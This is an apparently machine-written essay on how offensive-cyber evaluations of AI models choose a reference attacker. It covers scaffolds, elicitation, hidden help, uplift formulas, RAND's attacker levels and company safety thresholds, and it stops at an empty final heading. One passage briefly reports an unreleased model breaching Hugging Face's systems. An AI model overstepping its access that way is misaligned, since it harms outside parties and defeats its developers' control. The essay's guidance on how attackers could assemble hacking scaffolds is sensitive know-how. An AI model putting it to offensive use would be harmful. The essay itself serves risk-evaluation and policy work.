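# Whose tools does the test represent? Choosing the attacker behind the scaffold in evaluations of offensive AI

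## Scaffolds, uplift and the attacker a test stands for

Evaluations of offensive AI test how well an AI system can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. The results inform decisions about who gets access to a model and what safeguards it needs.

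These evaluations test a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or connect to a server by itself, so evaluators surround it with software that carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The scaffold is everything they put around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control code, and sometimes extra copies of a model working as sub-agents. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning.

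A better scaffold often means a higher score, and specialists often build the scaffold for a test. The attackers the test is supposed to anticipate range from curious teenagers to intelligence services. An intelligence service could build the same scaffold itself, but a teenager would have to download one, which may now be possible. How much danger a score indicates therefore depends on the reference attacker, the actor whose skill, money, time and access the test is meant to represent.

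### One run from start to finish

Many of these tests use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Finding the string proves success, so a program can mark the result. CTFs are small and artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists what its CTF suite leaves out, including hardened real-world targets and any need to keep access to a system after breaking in.

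A cyber range, a simulated network where an agent can safely attempt an attack of many steps, comes somewhat closer to a real operation. The ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* imitate small company networks with no active defence, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. A full attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

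The evaluator's share of the work is easiest to see in a simple CTF. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* is a public version of a set of CTFs from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. In one task, the model is prompted to find a flag in picoCTF's format and told that it has permission to read a certain file with the flag hidden in it. A successful run might go as follows.

1. The scaffold sends the model the prompt, along with a description of two tools. One runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and the other runs Python code.
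2. The model replies with a request to print the file.
3. The scaffold runs that command inside a sandbox, a sealed-off container, and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The output is a short program with the flag scrambled inside it. The model writes some Python to unscramble the text and asks the scaffold to run it.
5. The flag appears in the result. The model submits it, and the scoring program compares it with the right answer.

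Here the model contributed two commands and a submission, and people decided the rest. They wrote the prompt, chose the two tools, and allowed three wrong submissions and 50 messages. They also installed 20 system packages and 14 Python libraries in the container, some of them because solvers of such tasks commonly need them, according to Inspect Evals. The wording of a reminder can matter too. In April 2026 the maintainers changed the default agent, which added one sentence to the message that a stalled model receives, and they warned that the sentence may push models to submit earlier.

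Changes like these make it hard to compare results over time. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94 per cent of the 78 tasks in this version. In Google DeepMind's original test, years earlier, the best model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, solved 24 of 81 tasks. Most of the gap must come from the models, but the original test also offered only a shell, without the separate Python tool, and used a slightly different selection of tasks.

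The evaluator can also replace the whole scaffold. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, its testing software, shows how to swap a hand-assembled agent for an off-the-shelf one such as Claude Code, a general coding agent that an evaluator can use without security-specific engineering. The model and the tasks stay the same.

Testing the model alone, without a scaffold, does not work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes a minimum set-up without which an agent, lacking a loop, tools and memory, produces no result. A score of zero from such a test would reflect a set-up that no attacker would choose.

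### The dispute over expert-built scaffolds

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. Further training is also a form of elicitation. According to AISI, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

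One view is that this effort inflates the score. If a security engineer spends weeks writing prompts, choosing tools and splitting a break-in into stages, the resulting agent carries the engineer's knowledge, but the model gets the credit in a headline such as "the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks". Starace (2026) writes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that published scores "conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do". GAIA tests general assistants, not hacking, but the same criticism applies to hacking tests. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), also outside security, distinguishes open-ended tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily scaffolded ones, which test whether it can carry out and adapt a method that somebody else supplied. Much of what an unskilled attacker lacks is the ability to discover a method.

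The opposing view is that real attackers engineer their set-ups too, so a test with a plain one makes the model look safer than it is. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a benchmark's scaffold is only one configuration an adversary might use, and that adversaries might develop better ones. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, object that most audits of frontier models don't account for this. They showed that less than $36 of computing, with no expert help, could raise an agent's success on part of InterCode by more than 40 per cent. Proponents of this view worry about under-elicitation, or testing with a weaker set-up than the reference attacker would have. Makers of the most capable models who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*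 (2025) commit to minimising it.

Neither view is right about scores in general. The score is not just human work, because a scaffold cannot do the job without a good model. In the security competition that *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses, weak models did about equally badly in every scaffold. The reply that attackers also do this engineering is true only of attackers who are able to do it. Wei and colleagues themselves accept part of the first view. They barred outside knowledge and stronger models from their experiments because, they argue, outside knowledge "muddies the water" about whether the model contributed to the risk.

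The two sides have different attackers in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, states the principle as "Realism is an actor-relative property". McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, apply this principle to computing budgets. Results at very large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. One critic can object that no amateur could have built the scaffold, another that a state would have built a better one, and both can be correct about the same test.

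### Hidden help, under-elicitation and uplift

The disagreement becomes easier to handle with a few symbols. Let P be the score in the test, for example the share of tasks the agent solved. Let *a* be an attacker. Some scaffolds are attainable for *a*, meaning that *a* could build, buy or download them, or have a model write them, within its budget. A(*a*) is the best score that *a* could reach on the same tasks with the model, using any attainable scaffold. B(*a*) is the baseline, the score *a* would reach without the model but with all its ordinary tools. Then:

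- hidden help for *a* = max(0, P − A(*a*))
- under-elicitation for *a* = max(0, A(*a*) − P)
- uplift for *a* = A(*a*) − B(*a*)

Hidden help is the part of the score that comes from evaluator work the attacker could not reproduce. For any one attacker, at least one of hidden help and under-elicitation is zero, since P cannot be both above and below A(*a*). P does not appear in the formula for uplift, because uplift is a property of the attacker and the model that the test is meant to estimate.

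Suppose an evaluator builds a good scaffold, runs a model on a set of CTFs, and gets P = 60 per cent. The novice can manage an off-the-shelf agent and little else. The state team has its own engineers, who would build a better scaffold than the evaluator's.

| | Novice | State team |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, P | 60 | 60 |
| Best score with the model, A(*a*) | 35 | 80 |
| Hidden help | 25 | 0 |
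| Under-elicitation | 0 | 20 |
| Baseline without the model, B(*a*) | 5 | 70 |
| Uplift | 30 | 10 |

The same 60 per cent is 25 points too high for the novice and 20 points too low for the state team. The error passes straight into any estimate of uplift that uses P in place of A(*a*), because

P − B(*a*) = uplift + hidden help − under-elicitation.

For the novice, this subtraction gives an uplift of 55 points, but the true uplift is 30. For the state team it gives minus 10, which implies that the model made the team worse, but the model adds 10 points. An evaluator who reported only the state-team figure would conclude that the model was useless to professionals.

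Suppose somebody publishes the evaluator's scaffold as a public offensive framework (a ready-made scaffold for security testing that anyone can download), and the novice can afford to run it. The novice's A(*a*) rises to at least 60, and the hidden help falls to zero. The novice's uplift is now 55 points or more, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

The definitions also imply that if the reference attacker could have used the test's scaffold and budget, P cannot exceed A(*a*) except by luck. The score is then a minimum for what that attacker could do. If one attacker can attain everything that another can, and more, its A(*a*) is at least as high. Choosing a stronger reference attacker therefore never increases hidden help and never reduces under-elicitation.

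In practice, nobody can observe A(*a*) directly. It is a maximum over scaffolds that mostly do not exist yet, so an evaluator has to estimate it from what the attacker is known to have. The estimate can matter a great deal. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 model outperformed half of the human testers in a purpose-built scaffold, but only two of them in Codex, OpenAI's off-the-shelf coding agent. For an attacker who has Codex and cannot get the other scaffold, the higher result includes hidden help.

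### Help before the run and help during it

Evaluators can help an agent at two times. Before the run, they write the prompt, pick the tools and install the software. The prompt alone can reveal a lot. Dreadnode's *dangerous capabilities*, a set of CTFs from a security company, offers a single challenge with three prompts. The hardest only asks for the contents of a file on a web server, and the easiest names the type of attack to use. An agent that succeeds with the easiest prompt has shown that it can carry out the attack, but not that it would have thought of it without the hint.

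Help given during the run responds to what the agent has just done. A person might step in when the agent gets stuck, or the scaffold might release a hint on request, as in a geography quiz that AISI uses to illustrate its software. A milder form of help is telling the agent whether its answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiments, which were on subjects other than hacking, both with and without this feedback. In the runs without it, the model received only a neutral acknowledgement and had to judge for itself whether it had finished. For hacking, they used existing runs in which the agent was told whether it had succeeded but got no feedback on partial progress.

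Feedback of that sort probably gives the tested system little that a real attacker would lack. Wei and colleagues observe that attackers can usually tell when a hack has succeeded, because they get in or the secret text becomes readable. Retries can give an unrealistic advantage, however, because the evaluator can reset a sandbox at any time, while a real login page may lock the account after several failures. Wei and colleagues therefore allow repeated attempts only where the attacker could also start afresh, for example when working on a local copy of a program.

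The timing matters because the two kinds of help take different amounts of effort for an attacker to obtain. A prompt or a tool takes effort to build once. After that, anyone with a copy has all of it, so publishing a scaffold can remove the need for the skill that went into it. Live guidance takes an expert's time on every run, and a novice can't get it by downloading a file. A state team with its own specialists can supply both. If a person corrected the agent mid-run, the score measures the model and that person together, and it applies only to attackers who have someone similar available.

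Attackers can likewise use compute to improve an agent before deploying it or to run the agent during the attack, a distinction Wei and colleagues draw. A(*a*) has to include both within one budget.

### Claims about a ceiling and claims about uplift

Test results often support one of two claims. One is about the ceiling of a model's ability, meaning the best score anyone could get from it with any scaffold. The other is about uplift, meaning what the model adds for a particular attacker.

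Hidden help in building the scaffold does not undermine a claim about the ceiling. If experts spent a year on the scaffold and the agent then broke into the range, the model can be part of a system that breaks in, so the ceiling is at least that high. Live hints that give away the solution would undermine the claim, because the model would no longer be the one solving the task. Failure is much weaker evidence about the ceiling, since the model might succeed with a different scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026), a paper on creating agents for particular domains, argues for optimising scaffolds instead of engineering each one by hand, and supports this with a comparison on software issues. A model solved 147 issues with the best human-designed scaffold, but it solved 37 others with at least one of the competing scaffolds. A test that used only the best scaffold would have made those 37 look beyond the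 model's ability.

To make models comparable over time, AISI limits each of its narrower hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and uses a simple scaffold. It states that both choices understate what models can do. In its range experiment, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The capped scores are good evidence of how fast models are improving, but they don't show the most an attacker could achieve.

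A claim about uplift needs a baseline, which a CTF score doesn't provide. The direct way to get one is to compare people with and without the model. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 participants attempted security challenges, to measure the effect of AI access on lower-skilled attackers. The indirect way is to model the steps between a score and its consequences. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine separate risk models to relate benchmark performance to uplift in cyberattacks.

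The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls its CTF suite a meaningful proxy for uplift, but adds that strong performance is "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. The report is right that strong performance is not sufficient, but its claim of necessity is doubtful because the suite tests whether an agent can work alone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe attackers who use ordinary chat assistants to answer technical questions and debug malicious code, and they note that tests of autonomous agents do not effectively cover this use. A model could fail most of a CTF suite and still save such an attacker a good deal of time.

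## Choosing which attacker the test should represent

An evaluator can choose the reference attacker based on the decision the result will inform. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know who would become more dangerous by having it. An agency that warns hospitals and power companies about hacking needs to know what the most capable attackers can do now or will soon be able to do. These are different people with different tools, so a test that suits one decision can mislead in the other.

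### From the decision to the attacker

For example, Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, imitates a company network. Its design had a security review, and it contains no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

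This test is a reasonable basis for warning defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. A hospital has to prepare for attackers who have got past a model's safeguards, stolen the model, or waited for a less careful company to release a similar one. A test with the safeguards off represents those attackers fairly well. The lack of a security team in the test is a bigger gap, since many of the organisations receiving the warning have one.

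The same result is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI should sell access to the model, because customers get the version with safeguards. The attacker is then someone with an ordinary account, so the evaluator has to leave the safeguards on or estimate separately how often such a person would get past them. If a company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the attacker is anyone who downloads them, and that person can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, says that OpenAI tailors its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives further training as an example of what to try before releasing weights.

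Decisions about safeguards need the most detail about the attacker, because each safeguard stops only some people. OpenAI lists three ways to deal with malicious users: making the model refuse, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to trusted users. Refusals may stop someone who gives up after an afternoon, but they are less likely to stop a team that can work for months to get around them. Identity checks would deter many petty criminals, but an intelligence service can probably pass them.

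When a company decides whether to keep training a model or use it internally, the attacker may be the model itself. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). After that incident, and early signs of strong hacking ability in another model, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If the model is the reference attacker, its attainable scaffold includes whatever the company's researchers have already given it, such as their tools, their internal network and their computing budget. A test that uses the same set-up as the research cluster then contains no hidden help, however much expert work went into that set-up.

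### What goes into a profile

The labels "novice" and "state" are too vague to build a test from. Two evaluators could both claim to represent a novice while one allows an off-the-shelf agent and a $20 budget and the other allows a public offensive framework and $2,000. A usable profile specifies eight things, each of which determines part of the test.

| Dimension | What to record | What it settles in the test |
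|---|---|---|
| Skill in security | Which parts of the attack the person could do alone, and whether they would recognise a wrong turn | How much the prompt may reveal, and whether a person may correct the agent |
| Skill in AI engineering | Whether they can write a scaffold, adapt one, or only install one | Which scaffolds are attainable |
| Money | The total for the operation, and whether it includes pay | Tokens and number of attempts |
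| Staff | How many people, for how many hours | Live supervision, and how many agents they can manage at once |
| Time | Days, months or years | Time limits, and room to improve the scaffold between attempts |
| Model access | Ordinary account, vetted account, downloaded weights or stolen weights | Whether safeguards stay on, and whether further training is possible |
| Number of targets | One chosen victim, or any of thousands | Whether a low success rate still matters |
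| Tolerance of noise and failure | What happens if the victim notices | Whether the range needs defenders, and how many retries to allow |

The profile needs separate entries for the two kinds of skill because attackers often have one without the other. A machine-learning student who has never broken into anything could build a decent agent, but might not notice that it had spent three hours on a dead end. An experienced criminal would notice, but might have only an off-the-shelf agent. A single entry for "sophistication" would not distinguish between these two people.

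The number of targets can matter as much as skill. Suppose an agent breaks into 2 per cent of the networks it attacks. A criminal who uses it against 1,000 small businesses can expect about 20 break-ins and can ignore the 980 failures. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry has a 2 per cent chance, and a failed attempt may alert the ministry.

A little algebra shows how much noise matters to the spy. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let *q* be the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the operation down. Suppose the attempts are independent and the spy keeps trying until one succeeds or the defenders step in. An attempt either succeeds, or fails unnoticed and leaves the spy back at the start, so the overall chance of success *S* satisfies

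*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* at 20 per cent, a persistent spy is certain to get in eventually if nobody is watching. If defenders notice one failure in twenty, the chance drops to 83 per cent, and if they notice half, to 33 per cent. A range with no defenders sets *q* to zero. This is roughly right for the criminal, who has another 999 businesses to try, but it greatly overstates the danger from the spy.

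### RAND's five levels

Evaluators can base some entries on existing work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Each level sets a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
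| OC1: amateur attempts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access from inside |
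| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

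Nevo and colleagues drew up these levels to work out how an AI company should protect its model weights from theft. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from one co-author's security company, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the framework to the theft of research ideas, with 44 ways to attack. In both cases the levels help a company decide how strong its own defences should be, rather than classify people who might misuse a model.

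Some of the levels therefore fit tests of offensive AI badly. Even OC1, the lowest, describes someone broadly capable in information security. Many worries about AI hacking centre on unskilled people, who fall below OC1, so an evaluator who wants to represent a novice has to add a level. The levels also leave out skill in building AI agents, which strongly affects the scaffold an attacker could get.

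The budgets cover one operation against one well-defended company, whereas a ransomware gang may spread its money over hundreds of victims. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each for a year. If that has to cover their pay, little remains for computing, so an evaluator should decide what the budget includes before converting it into tokens.

Cheap computing also makes an attacker's budget a poorer guide to what they can do. At $50 each, the price of the fastest Zero Energy run, an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would buy about 20 runs and an OC3 gang's $1 million would buy 20,000. The OC1 attacker's main obstacle to repeating that test is probably access, since AISI had a copy of the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. A profile that recorded only the OC level would leave out access. The levels are still useful for describing staff, time and money, because they give specific figures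 that readers can dispute.

### Which attackers the companies' thresholds name

When a test informs a company's own safety policy, the policy may already imply a reference attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, High means meaningful help to "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and one way to reach Critical involves helping an expert. The framework doesn't specify an actor in its cyber thresholds.

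A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But bottlenecks differ between attackers. A novice lacks knowledge, while a gang of ten professionals has the knowledge but not enough time. A model that worked well only under expert direction could remove the gang's bottleneck but do little for the novice.

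OpenAI partly filled this gap in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The second of the framework's three cyber tiers repeats the High threshold but adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The tier gives no headcount or budget. "Small organizations" could reasonably mean RAND's OC3, with ten professionals and $1 million, but five amateurs sharing a subscription are also a small organisation, and representing them would require a very different test.

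The Critical threshold applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or carry out novel attacks from only a high-level goal. Evaluators still need to name an attacker, even if that person does almost nothing during the attack, because the first criterion refers to a "tool-augmented model" and somebody has to supply the tools. Tools that only the evaluator could build would count as hidden help even if nobody intervened during the run.

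OpenAI has already applied this threshold. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. In "expert-led" assessments, the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence about the ceiling of Astra's ability. To judge which attackers could get the same results, a reader would also need to know what the experts contributed, such as whether they chose which parts of the browser to examine.

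OpenAI was still using the thresholds in November, when it rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity in a system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, but the plans it published in August dealt with monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, and did not mention naming attackers in the cyber thresholds.

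Anthropic's policy has changed more often. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July. Version 2.2, which applied until February, kept cyber operations under assessment but set no formal threshold for them, so it did not specify an attacker for evaluators to represent. The 2026 versions rely heavily on risk reports, so those are the natural place to look for Anthropic's assumptions about who might misuse a particular model. Because versions can change this quickly, evaluators who test against a company's policy should record which version they used.

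Google DeepMind at first named an attacker and later stopped. The original version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Version 3, from September 2025, refers instead to uplift with high-impact attacks that is sufficient to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The newer wording can cover every kind of attacker at once, but it doesn't remove the need for profiles. If *n*(*a*) is the number of attackers of type *a*, and *h*(*a*) is the extra harm each would be expected to do with the model, then

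additional expected harm = the sum of *n*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) over all types of attacker.

Estimating this total requires deciding what the types of attacker are and what each could do with the model. A small uplift for a very large number of petty criminals could outweigh a large uplift for a few states, or the other way round.

### What European and American guidance requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models, offers companies a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. In its appendix on model evaluations, signatories agree to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. They also agree to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools.

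The words "at least" set only a minimum. The rule protects against under-elicitation, since a company cannot test with a bare shell if the relevant criminals have something better, but it does not limit hidden help. A company could meet its commitment with a scaffold far beyond the reach of any relevant attacker and publish a score that none of those attackers could reproduce.

Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories recognise that risk assessment should include "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. They also recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research. These principles suggest testing with the tools an attacker will probably have while the model is on the market. A model released in January may still be on sale in December, when the novice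 may have a much better scaffold.

American guidance is less demanding. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises developers to work from threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how. It attributes misuse risk partly to malicious actors' "motivations, resources, and constraints", and covers only marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. Marginal risk is close to uplift, so a high score alone does not measure it.

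The institute also acknowledges that profiling is hard and that organisations may be unable to simulate accurately an attacker's "resources, time, or access to infrastructure or niche expertise". An evaluator should probably give a range for most entries in a profile, and should not expect a test to distinguish reliably between neighbouring levels such as OC1 and OC2.

### Why not always use the strongest scaffold?

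The main alternative to relying on such uncertain profiles is to test every model with the strongest scaffold available, whoever the attacker might be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines this rule with matching the test to the attacker. Its evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model, using "the best presently-available scaffolds". These two requirements are consistent only if the adversary can get the best scaffolds. A state may well be able to, but a test that uses them could greatly overstate what a novice could get out of the model.

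There is a good case for the rule. The worst attacks matter most, and the groups able to carry them out are the ones most able to build good scaffolds. Scaffolds also spread, so one that only specialists have today may be public next year. Evaluators tend to under-elicit because they often have limited time before a release, while attackers have as long as the model stays available. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. If even the best scaffold in the test is probably worse than what attackers will eventually have, deliberately choosing a weaker one looks reckless.

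The rule is most useful when the model scores low. If the test gives the model every scaffold and budget that any relevant attacker could attain, a low score clears the model for all of those attackers, barring bad luck, and nobody has to agree on who they are. A high score doesn't support a similar conclusion about all of them. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that doing well on them doesn't prove it has.

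Failures of that kind are becoming rarer. When a model breaks into AISI's hardest range in all 12 attempts, a test with the strongest scaffold can no longer clear the model. Evaluators then need to find out who could do the same, and the rule doesn't help with that. In the example from the first section, a test with the state team's scaffold would give P = 80. Subtracting the state team's baseline of 70 would give its correct uplift of 10 points. Subtracting the novice's baseline of 5 would give 75 points, but the novice's true uplift is 30, and the other 45 points are hidden help.

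An error like this can lead a company to choose the wrong safeguards. Imagine two models, X and Y, that both score 80 per cent with the strongest scaffold, so a company that tested only with that scaffold would see no difference between them. With an off-the-shelf agent, X scores 70 per cent and Y scores 10. Anyone with an account can get most of X's capability, so its maker should concentrate on refusals and on monitoring ordinary users. Y is dangerous mainly when used by groups that can build the strongest scaffold, so its maker might do more good by protecting the weights from theft and checking its heaviest users, while leaving other customers mostly alone.

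Giving both models every safeguard would avoid the choice, but safeguards take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of internal training and evaluation uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Blanket restrictions also hinder defenders who use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The rule also gives less protection against under-elicitation than its name suggests, because the scaffold that is strongest overall can still fail on tasks that weaker ones solve, as in *ReCreate*.

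The argument that scaffolds spread is the hardest to answer, because if Y's scaffold became public, Y would immediately become something like X. A company that runs Y on its own servers can watch for new public frameworks, retest with them, and tighten its safeguards if the novice's score rises. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because it no longer controls the copies. Companies should therefore test with the strongest scaffold when deciding whether to publish weights, or when trying to clear a model altogether. Matched tests are more useful for a hosted model, provided the company does retest.

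### Testing two or three attackers

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running the same tasks with set-ups that represent two or three attackers. A single profile can easily be wrong, and the reader cannot tell how much the error matters. With a weak attacker and a strong one, the reader can see whether the result depends on the choice. How much engineering a criminal gang could really do matters little if a model scores 60 per cent in one set-up and 65 in the other, but it becomes the most important question about the test if the scores are 10 and 80.

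The choice of attackers should depend on the decision the test will inform. One should be the weakest attacker whose success would change that decision. For a company about to offer a model to the public, this might be a person with no security training, an ordinary account and an off-the-shelf agent. Another should be the strongest attacker that the planned safeguards are supposed to stop, perhaps a criminal group of about OC3 size that can adapt a public framework. A state team is worth adding if the result will also inform decisions about protecting the weights or warning defenders. It may add little to a decision about refusals, because a state team could probably get round them.

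Using more than three attacker profiles would rarely help. Each extra profile needs its own estimates of skill, budget and access, and the uncertainty in those estimates soon exceeds the differences between the attackers.

The comparison also checks the evaluator's work. A criminal group could always use the novice's off-the-shelf agent, so its best score cannot be lower than the novice's. If the novice scores higher by more than chance would explain, the scaffold built for the group is bad, and the group's score understates what it could do. An evaluator who tested only the group might have published the low score without suspecting a problem.

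The extra runs need not cost much. Running a second set-up twelve times would cost $600 in computing at $50 a run, the price of the fastest Zero Energy run, and $6,000 at ten times that price. Engineers' time to prepare each scaffold may well cost more, and so may measuring what each attacker achieves without the model.

However many attacker profiles the evaluator uses, it should write them down before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a company can choose the attacker to suit the result, deciding that its test represented a state if the result is alarming or all attackers if it is reassuring.

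## Finding out what tooling that attacker has

After profiling the reference attacker, an evaluator needs to work out which scaffolds that attacker could get. By late 2026 anyone could download a hacking agent, and hackers working for governments were among those who did. The common shortcut of assuming that only skilled teams can build the tooling was reasonable only when anyone who wanted a hacking agent had to write one.

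### Sorting the scaffold part by part

A more reliable method is to take the scaffold apart and ask how the attacker would get each piece. An attacker can download a piece, buy it, have a model write it, or build it by hand. The steps below cover those routes in that order, because downloading usually takes the least skill and building takes the most.

1. List everything the model would lose if the evaluator handed over the model alone. Give a separate line to anything the evaluator could remove separately. A prompt that explains the tools and a hint about the target's weak point are therefore two items. Include any help that people give during the run.
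2. Look for a free public version of each item. Note when it came out, and check that it does the job without changes.
3. If there is no free version, find the price of a commercial one, or of hiring somebody to do the work. Compare the price with the money in the profile.
4. If the item is not for sale, ask a model to write it. Use a model the attacker could use, with the safeguards the attacker would face. Somebody who has not seen the test should write the request, in words the attacker might plausibly choose.
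5. If the model fails, estimate how long the attacker would need to build the item by hand. The evaluator's own timesheets are a good starting point.
6. Add up the cheapest routes, including the work of connecting the pieces, and compare the total with the money and time in the profile.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. A security engineer who asks a model for a tool will probably name the right technique and mention the errors to watch for, while a novice may only be able to ask for help getting into a network. If the tool works because of the details the engineer supplied, it contains hidden help, even though the model wrote all the code.

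Step 6 matters because the items share one budget. If *c*ᵢ is the cost of item *i* by its cheapest route, the whole scaffold is attainable only if

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ + cost of connecting them ≤ budget.

Suppose a scaffold has five items that each take two days to build, and connecting them takes another three days. Someone with a free week could build any one of the items but not the whole scaffold, which would take 13 days.

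The table sorts an invented scaffold for two attackers, a novice and a criminal group. The novice has no security training, an ordinary account and a few hundred dollars. The group has ten professionals and $1 million, like RAND's OC3.

| Item | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Loop that runs the model's commands | Buy: comes with an off-the-shelf agent | Buy |
| Standard security tools | Download | Download |
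| Notes that carry over between sessions | Have a model write it | Have a model write it |
| Sub-agents that divide up the attack | Download, in a public offensive framework | Download, then adapt |
| Tool made for the target's unusual software | Doubtful: a model might write it | Build |
| Hint naming the target's weak point | Not attainable | Build: staff investigate the target |
| Engineer who steps in when the agent is stuck | Not attainable: too expensive to hire | Already on the staff |

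When the test represents a novice, the hint and the engineer are the clearest sources of hidden help. The amount of work that went into an item is a poor guide to whether a novice could have it. The evaluator's staff may have spent a month on the sub-agents and five minutes on the hint, but the hint is the one a novice couldn't get.

Each item also needs a note on whether the attacker could use it. A novice can install a network scanner without being able to tell a real finding from a false one. Evidence on real attackers suggests that using the tools may now be harder than getting them.

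### How much a state team had to build

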